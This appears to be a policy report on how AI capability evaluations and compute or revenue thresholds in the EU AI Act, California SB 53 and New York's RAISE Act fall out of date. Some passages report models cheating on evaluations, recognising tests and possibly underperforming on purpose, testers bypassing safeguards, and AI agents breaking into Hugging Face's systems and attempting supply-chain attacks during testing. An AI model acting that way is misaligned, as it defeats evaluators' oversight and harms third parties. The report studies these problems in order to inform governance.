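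As models improve, tests can also saturate, meaning scores get too high to distinguish one model from another. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, even under the cap. AISI could tell that the model's time horizon was long, but had no harder tasks to find its limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that they are increasingly expensive to build and validate.

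A high score on a saturated test shows that a model has the ability tested, but it can't rule out a more advanced one. Both Astra models succeeded in every run of Zero Energy, so the test needs a harder version after its first use. Their results differ only in time and cost. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Leaked test questions cause the opposite error, making scores too high. If the questions or answers get into a model's training data, the model may reproduce a memorized solution that it couldn't have worked out. Scores from before the leak remain valid, and a failure after the leak is stronger evidence of inability than a failure before it.

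GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in a web browser component, but only 39.0% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memory may explain part of this gap, but the newer flaws could also be harder. Sarah Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model also found previously unknown flaws in browsers and operating systems, so memory can't fully explain its skill.

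Cheating similarly inflates scores. AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On METR's tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A success is therefore solid evidence only after someone has checked how the model achieved it.

Test results also become less reliable when models can recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that such recognition has become more common, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. In an experiment at AISI, an AI agent in an isolated test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

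A model that recognises a test may fail it on purpose, so its failures are weaker evidence of inability than those of an older model that couldn't recognise the test. Recognition alone doesn't prove that a model behaves differently, though. Genuine successes are still evidence of capability, because a model can't complete a hard attack by holding back. Recognition most weakens tests of how a model chooses to behave, since good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

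### The arithmetic of evidence age

If a measured ability doubles every d months, then L months after the measurement it is 2^(L/d) times the measured level, because it has doubled L/d times. After a year, the factor is 8 if the ability doubles every four months and about 3.3 if it doubles every seven.

METR's January 2026 update gives three doubling times for the time horizon at a 50% success rate. Growth is faster in the estimates that cover shorter, more recent periods.

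| Period | Doubling time | Evidence 6 months old | Evidence 12 months old | Evidence 18 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.6 | 6.9 | 18 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 17 | 71 |

The table gives 3.6 for year-old evidence instead of 3.3 because it uses METR's doubling time of 196 days, about six and a half months, which METR rounds to seven. By October 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 129 days, with a 95% range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert. At that rate, a year-old measurement is too low by a factor of about 7, with a range of 5 to 11.

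As a rough check, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about one hour in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours a year later. This roughly twelvefold rise falls between the table's factors of 6.9 and 17, but one pair of models can't confirm the formula, especially since estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain.

The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's January update added 73 tasks and removed 15, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

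Doubling times can also go out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. The British government publicised this figure on December 18 in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February, AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. In April, minister Liz Kendall told business leaders that capabilities were doubling every four months, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the 4.7-month trend.

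For year-old evidence, this revision raises the growth factor from 2.8, based on an eight-month doubling time, to 5.9, based on 4.7 months. An official who used the December figure to correct a measurement that old would have made less than half the necessary adjustment. In December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had also warned that cyber risk assumptions "can become outdated in months, not years", according to CyberScoop.

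The formula assumes smooth growth, but abilities rise in steps as companies release new models. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on November 10 to 13 and published the results about three weeks later. With a four-month doubling time, the formula estimates that results this old understate abilities by only about 12%. That is a fair average, but the results would have stayed current if no new model had come out in those three weeks, and would have been far more outdated if a much stronger one had.

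### Why a doubled time horizon is not a doubled risk

Risk does not necessarily grow by the same factor as the time horizon, which measures only the difficulty of the tasks that AI can complete. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a computer can score them. AI does worse on messier tasks, and a real attack is messier than a test because defenders may respond.

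Even within a test, doubling a model's time horizon can have a large or small effect. Under a simple curve of the kind METR fits, a model with a 50% time horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability h/(h + t). For a 20-hour attack, increasing the time horizon from one hour to two nearly doubles the chance of success, from 5% to 9%. Increasing it from 40 hours to 80 raises the chance by only a fifth, from 67% to 80%.

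Attackers can also try more than once. The April version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which would raise the chance over five attempts to 99%, far less than a doubling. However, an alert security team might prevent further attempts after the first failure.

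The harm then depends on how many people want to attack, whether they can get an unrestricted model and how quickly defenders fix their systems. Risk may rise more slowly than ability because the same skills help defenders find and repair flaws. But it could also rise faster, because the most serious attacks have long relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, as Kendall's letter noted. If one more doubling lets many less skilled people carry out such attacks, the number of capable attackers could far more than double.

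The evidence-age formula therefore corrects only an estimate of ability, not the risk estimate that depends on it.

### Arguments from inability

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it can't do the harmful thing. In November 2024, AISI published a template for using this argument in a safety case about offensive cyber capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An argument from inability typically has three premises: an attack requires some ability, a good test would reveal that ability, and the model fails the test.

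The argument works only if the model failed because it lacked the ability. The Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the equipment. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer version completed the range about a month later.

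Arguments that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause serious harm expire before other safety arguments, because developers are working to make models more capable. A developer that relies on safeguards can improve them as its models improve. But keeping a model unable to carry out a cyberattack may mean making it worse at programming and problem-solving in general, which are much of what customers pay for.

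OpenAI's recent models show how the argument from inability can fail. The company rated GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber capability "High", below its "Critical" level. A model is Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for the forthcoming Astra model. By then, it could no longer argue that the model was safe because it lacked Critical capability, although it had not yet established that the model was Critical. OpenAI rated the model Critical when it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

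Once a model is able to do dangerous tasks, its safeguards can still be a reason to think a release is safe, but they have limits too. By the end of 2025, AISI's testers needed several hours to find a general way around a model's safety rules, up from minutes for the previous generation. They still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

Developers can't rely on such safeguards once they publish a model's weights. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models had cyber capabilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027, and Haigh expects one during 2027. AISI cautions that the past gap does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

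An argument from inability could carry an estimated expiry date. If a dangerous task is G times as long as the longest task models can reliably do, and this time horizon doubles every d months, models will be able to do it in about d × log₂(G) months. A task eight times as long is three doublings away, or 12 months if d is four and 21 months if d is seven.

A safety test's projected expiry date can be badly wrong if the measurement doesn't match the threat. With 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete cyber tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability. The Last Ones, a cyber range, would take an expert about 20 hours, which is 75 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. If the length of tasks models could complete doubled every eight months, as AISI had estimated, success would have been about 50 months away. With AISI's revised doubling time of 4.7 months, it would have been 29 months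 away. Mythos Preview first completed the range within seven months of Sonnet 4.5's release.

Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, which explains part of the difference. The calculation also used the wrong conditions. The 16-minute figure assumed a small budget and 80% reliability, but Mythos Preview had up to 100 million tokens and needed to succeed only once. A more useful expiry date would assume the budget a serious attacker could afford and the lowest success rate that would still make an attack worthwhile.

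Some tasks that earlier models could not do were still beyond GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of 226 security challenges on real systems, grouped by difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the hardest level, called Elite. In September 2026, this was good evidence that the best public model could not do the hardest of this work under Irregular's test conditions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, so the same claim about the best public model now needs a new test.

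## How laws built on proxies for capability go out of date

Several of the best-known AI laws depend on a number that stays the same until someone changes it, whereas an evaluator can repeat a safety test within weeks of a new model's release. The drafters of these laws wanted to cover the most capable models and identified them by proxies, quantities that are easier to measure than capability and tend to rise with it. The European Union uses training compute, and California and New York combine it with the developer's revenue.

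### Why legislators count computation and revenue

Companies need to know in advance whether a law will apply to them. A developer can calculate how much computation a planned training run will use, but can't test a model until it exists, and even then the results vary with the test conditions. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to this reasoning in the recitals of the EU's AI Act, which say that training takes so much planning that a provider should know before finishing a model that it will cross the Act's computation threshold.

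Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue in detail for using training compute as a proxy. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the amount is easy to calculate. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Developers also have a reason not to evade a threshold by cutting training compute, because doing so usually produces a worse model. Heim and Koessler accept that capability tests and risk estimates are better guides to danger, but these are much harder to carry out and mostly come too late to serve as a trigger.

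One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would therefore take about a thousand such chips running for a year, and more in practice, since real training runs don't reach full speed. In late 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still put the number of companies developing models above that threshold at "a handful".

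California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and revenue is a guide to which companies can afford to comply. Companies already calculate revenue for their accounts, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do.

### What the thresholds trigger

Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (official text as amended in July 2026), a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

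Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the articles that set out the consequences. The provider must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. An open-source provider also loses its exemption from supplying technical documentation. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission has been able since August 2026 to inspect models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

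Both American laws have a second tier. The table is based on the legal texts in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, and in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Large frontier developer | Has trained or begun training such a model, and earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | The same |
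| Duties of every frontier developer | Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | The same, but with 72 hours to report |
| Extra duties of large ones | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments; report to the state on risks from internal use | The same, plus register with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
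| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |

The basic facts include the model's release date, its intended uses and the languages it supports. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold doesn't have to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing could train a model as capable as any other and have only the lighter duties.

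The revenue test also uses the previous year's revenue. A developer whose revenue grew fivefold, from $300 million in 2026 to $1.5 billion in 2027, would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. The leading AI companies' combined revenue grew nearly that fast in 2025.

New York's RAISE Act first used compute to identify large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state replaced this test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

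### How a compute threshold drifts

Better training methods and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If reaching an ability takes C operations today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, it takes C/g^t operations after t years. With g = 3, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. The EU presumption then no longer covers a new model with that ability, although the model is as capable as those the presumption was written for.

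| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 50 | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^19 |

The rows run from 2 to 50 because nobody knows g well. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The 60 matches MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute required halves about every two months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about 3, but it measures the falling price of running open models, which is a somewhat different quantity.

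High values of g can't hold for long. At g = 50, three years would reduce 10^25 FLOP to about three days' work for a single A100 chip. Even at g = 10, one chip would need only about a year, which is hard to believe. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about its own best guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make the newer model's training about a million times as efficient, yet their designs don't look that different.

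Part of the explanation may be that some improvements help more at larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern is general, efficiency measured on the largest models overstates what a developer with a small budget can do, and models under a threshold will gain new abilities more slowly than the table suggests.

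The uncertainty about g matters less for an old threshold than for a new one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold. A developer could match GPT-4 while staying below the threshold about four months after its release if g is 10, eight months if g is 3, and thirteen months if g is 2. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply 29 months after the release, by which time a developer could have done this at any of these values of g.

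Few people now worry about a model only as good as GPT-4, but for more dangerous abilities it matters how long a threshold continues to cover them. If an ability first takes C FLOP, and the compute it requires falls by a factor of g each year, it drops below a threshold of T FLOP after log(C/T)/log(g) years. For example, suppose a new ability takes 10^27 FLOP (an invented figure). With g = 10, it falls below California's threshold of 10^26 after one year and the EU's threshold of 10^25 after two. With g = 3, it takes about two years and four years. A lower threshold lasts longer, but it also covers more harmless models.

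### Gains that the count misses

The formula represents efficiency as a steady improvement in training, but developers can also make a model more capable in ways that add little or nothing to the total counted under the law.

Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI's post cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed 3% as much compute. Whether distillation avoids a compute threshold depends on how the law is written. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which should include at least some of the larger model's work. California and New York count compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but their laws don't mention generating data. A company that trained a small model on another company's outputs could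 argue that only its own training run counts.

Expert advice on post-training, the further training after a model's main run, also went out of date. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators leave post-training out when counting a model's training compute, because it usually took around 1% as much compute as the main run. They knew that it could improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, by scaling up post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 was the better model but had the lower compute total under the law, so the proxy ranked the two models in the wrong order. This may have been an exception, because Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

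California and New York do count post-training compute. That corrects the total, but a FLOP spent on post-training may still add far more capability than one spent on the main training run.

The same problem appears with smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large, from early 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold of 10^25. It estimates that training OpenAI's o4-mini, a much stronger reasoning model from 2025, probably took less than the threshold.

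None of these totals includes inference compute. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the EU's threshold, a similar British benchmark and a since-revoked 2023 US executive order impose no duties based on it. In Ansari's hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. The effect itself is real. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would usually have failed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range if it had been held to the token limit of the institute's standard tests.

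Counting inference compute in law would be difficult because a training run is one large project by one developer, while inference consists of millions of requests from different customers, and monitoring them raises privacy problems. Ansari rates twenty ways to oversee AI during inference and finds that fifteen rely on commercial technology already in use. None is adequate against a state that runs the models itself and wants to evade oversight.

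### More and more models above the threshold

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used for leading models grows about fourfold each year, so training runs of a size that was exceptional when a law was drafted soon become common.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. Its list includes GPT-4 and other models from 2023 that are no longer frontier models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months.

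California's higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP only briefly delays the growth in the number of models covered. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have exceeded it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, seven months before California enacted its law. On current trends, there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. California's revenue test limits the burden, because many of the additional models may come from developers too small for the heavier duties. The EU's systemic-risk rules have no revenue test, so the regulator may have to supervise several times as many models with the same staff.

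Regulators have reason to lower a compute threshold when capable models fall below it, and to raise it when ordinary models exceed it. The EU would have to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP after two years to keep pace with training compute that grows fourfold a year. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year (g = 10), continuing to cover that ability would mean lowering the threshold to 10^23 FLOP over the same period, 1,600 times below the raised threshold.

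Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on what legislators want. The Commission explained in 2024 that the Act is meant for the most advanced models of the time, or those with an equivalent impact, which mostly favours raising the threshold. *The Closing Window* focuses on models dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, however far behind the frontier they are. Covering those models requires lowering the threshold, and compute limits will stop working if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train one. California's legislators chose to regulate frontier models, but stated in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

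### Thresholds as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changeable for fixed thresholds, and calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler reply that this mistakes the purpose of a compute threshold, which should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look, so that regulators learn about them and developers spend enough on understanding them. Capability tests and risk assessments can then determine which safeguards a model needs.

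Compute thresholds are useful as a first filter even though compute is a crude measure of danger. False alarms are tolerable because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some testing and paperwork, and in the EU the provider can contest the model's status. The filter also works before a model is finished, when its capabilities can't yet be tested. And if a dangerous ability appears first in the most expensive models, regulators can use the filter to find and study those models before cheaper ones have the same ability. They may not have long, since leading open-weight models have been only months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities.

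The defence is weaker for models that the filter misses, because later tests can't correct the error if nobody runs them. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. California and New York define a frontier model by training compute alone, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is outside their definitions even if someone discovers that it is dangerous.

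The usefulness of a compute threshold as a filter also depends on what the law requires once it has been applied. In the EU, a provider above the threshold must test its model, and the Commission can check. In California, a large developer publishes summaries of its own assessments under a framework it wrote, and a smaller one doesn't have to assess catastrophic risk. The argument that compute only decides who gets tested therefore describes the EU's law much better than California's.

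Outsiders may find it harder to check a model's training compute than Heim and Koessler hoped. Many developers don't publish the figure, so Epoch AI often has to infer it from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to place a model on the wrong side of a nearby threshold. Cloud companies could make better estimates from their own records, but only for developers that rent chips from them.

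A compute threshold needs updating even if it is used as a filter. Heim and Koessler themselves want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures as compute becomes a worse guide to risk. Writing two years later with inference in mind, Ansari also keeps thresholds as a first screen but says they are not enough.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU AI Act shows how long such a number can take to go from draft to enforcement. Dates from August 2024 onwards come mainly from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

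| Date | The law | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3, less than a year old, writes fluent paragraphs |
| November 2022 | Negotiations continue | ChatGPT is released |
| 2023 | Negotiators settle on 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 comes out in March |
| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | A few months later, the best score on FrontierMath is still 2% |
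| February 2, 2025 | The first bans apply | Agents reliably finish some coding tasks of under ten minutes |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | AI has just reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties begins | AI has taken over a simulated company network without human help |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes or child abuse material apply | AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem |
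| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit apply | Not yet known |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products apply | Not yet known |

The EU's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were, which doesn't work well for a model that people use for everything from homework to programming. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the Act's progress, records that the Parliament and the Council of member governments added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The delay helped in this case, because if the EU had adopted the proposal unchanged in eighteen months, the Act would have been finished just before ChatGPT came out, without that chapter.

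After that, the delay only made the evidence older. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and enforcement began after 44 months. At the average rate METR measured from 2019, the length of software tasks AI could complete would have grown more than a hundredfold over those 44 months.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the Act itself took more than three years. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the proposal to November 19, 2025, and entry into force to July 27, 2026. But much of the amendment postponed existing rules. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses by sixteen months, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for regulated products by a year.

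The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the bodies needed to check compliance, not to AI progress. As a result, rules for hiring and credit systems that were first proposed in 2021 won't apply until more than six and a half years later. By then, employers may be using AI in ways the drafters had no reason to consider.

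The deepfake ban is a clearer response to new technology. The recitals cite systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, which have been widely used since the EU adopted the Act in June 2024. The ban began to apply about two and a half years after the Act's adoption, although legislators needed only months once they had a proposal to amend.

The amended AI Act still set the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP on July 27, 2026, six days before enforcement began. In February, the Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but given low priority to updating the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April, experts and several governments had called for a new number, but Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to one.

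## Review on a schedule

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission update the compute threshold but sets no date for doing so. Other institutions set a date for the next review, so it starts even if nobody has noticed a problem. Some of these reviews update the evidence about AI and others reconsider the rules, but the reviewers can seldom change a rule themselves.

| What comes up for review | Who reviews it | How often | What the reviewers can change |
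|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence on advanced AI (International AI Safety Report) | Independent experts | About once a year, with shorter updates | Nothing binding |
| Evidence on AI generally (UN panel) | 40 independent experts | Once a year, plus briefs | Nothing binding |
| AI Act: high-risk uses and banned practices | European Commission | Once a year | The high-risk list, but not the bans |
| AI Act: compute threshold | European Commission | "When necessary" | The threshold, unless legislators object |
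| California SB 53: definitions | State Department of Technology | Once a year, first by January 1, 2027 | Nothing, only recommends |
| Illinois: large frontier developers | Independent auditors | Once a year from 2028 | Nothing in the law |
| US air quality standards | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Every five years | The standards |

Scheduled review is older than AI policy. In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed US environmental, health and safety regulation for what they called planned adaptation, also known as planned adaptive regulation. Under this approach, a regulator commits in advance to re-examining a rule and arranges the research needed to do so. Without that research, officials can only reread the old evidence. The researchers found few programmes that did both.

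Sunset clauses put more pressure on legislators to make a decision, because the law expires unless they renew it, but they don't ensure that the decision is careful. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed in March 2020, when politicians could not agree on the terms of renewal. An AI safety rule could also lapse through deadlock while it was still needed.

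### Refreshing the evidence

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio and colleagues say that outside specialists read the early drafts, and a full draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers have the final say over the content. They make no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about policy can use the report as a common account of the facts, but the reviews take time.

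The first edition came out in January 2025. By October, its chair and two lead writers thought one report a year was too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) point out that reasoning models were new and of uncertain importance in January, but millions of people were using them daily by the autumn. The team therefore added two shorter Key Updates. The *First key update*, on capabilities and risks, is dated October 15, and the *Second key update*, on safeguards, is dated November 25 (both Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The next full edition followed in February 2026.

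Even the first Key Update went out of date quickly. It put the best score on the FrontierMath benchmark at about 25%. By the end of the year, eleven weeks later, the top score was 40.7%. The following July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported 88%, using data from the spring.

That panel is the UN's counterpart to the *International AI Safety Report*. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it 40 members who serve three-year terms, with no more than two from the same country or employer. They must produce one summary report a year, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel's co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The panel may not cover military AI, so governments need another source to update their assumptions about AI weapons.

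The July 2026 report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was preliminary, and the panel promised to keep revising it. The next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

The panel can publish thematic briefs in the meantime. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during internal testing its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Common Dreams, *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*). About two months later, the panel released a brief on the incident (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel does not need UN approval for its findings, which removes one source of delay.

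Reports published regularly can still disagree. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, yet their FrontierMath scores for the start of 2025 differ: the Key Update gives about 10%, and the UN panel gives 19%. The higher figure matches Epoch AI's own test of OpenAI's o3, which the public could not yet use in January, so the lower one may count only released models. Someone who combined the two sources without checking could get the rate of progress badly wrong.

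Both groups also depend on what companies disclose. The UN panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A review published on time can therefore still miss what a company knows about its unreleased models.

### Who can change the rules

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the compute threshold when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would use a delegated act, which changes specified details of a law without going through the full legislative process.

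The Commission must first consult experts from each member state, and the European Parliament or the Council of member governments can withdraw its power at any time (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XI*). Once the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three (Article 97, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A change adopted at the start of January could take effect in April, or in July if either extends the deadline. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act took longer, though it was fast for ordinary legislation.

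The European Commission calls the Act "easy and quick to adapt" on its *Scope and objectives* page. That fairly describes the procedure, but the threshold was still at its original value in July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force.

The threshold is the number most exposed to technical progress, but the yearly review doesn't cover it. The European Commission's *Article 112* requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. The Commission can change the high-risk list by delegated act, but a new ban needs legislation. The first review with a fixed date that clearly covers the threshold is due on August 2, 2029, when the Commission must review the whole Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 174*.

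The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can flag a model sooner. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can issue an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* specifies that at least a simple majority of the panel must agree. The Commission may then designate the model as posing systemic risk, even if its training compute was below the threshold. The Commission's AI Office may also evaluate models that already have this status, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* adds that the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this.

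These alerts can catch a dangerous model that the threshold misses. But the panel may decide not to send one, the Commission may decide not to act on it, and an alert doesn't change the threshold for the next model.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply. Its recommendations go to the legislature. The threshold of 10^26 operations stays in force unless legislators change it, even if the department considers it outdated.

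SB 53 also requires large developers to review their own safety frameworks at least once a year. This review may have more practical effect than the review of the definitions, because a company can change its framework without waiting for the legislature, but it has the drawback that the company is reviewing itself.

In July 2026, Illinois passed what Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit can reveal that a company's practices have fallen behind, but it leaves the legal definitions unchanged. A yearly audit also suits a company's procedures better than its models, because a model released soon after one audit may be replaced before the next.

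### The record of US air quality reviews

The US air quality standards, which McCray, Oye and Petersen counted among their few examples of planned adaptation, show how a fixed review timetable works over decades. Since 1977, the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review the limits for common pollutants every five years, with advice from a committee of independent scientists. The EPA can change the limits itself. The timing of its decisions on the health standard for ozone, the main ingredient of smog, is typical.

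| Decision on ozone | Years since the previous decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | – | 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour |
| 1993 | 14 | No change |
| 1997 | 4 | 0.08, averaged over eight hours |
| 2008 | 11 | 0.075 |
| 2015 | 7 | 0.070 |
| 2020 | 5 | No change |

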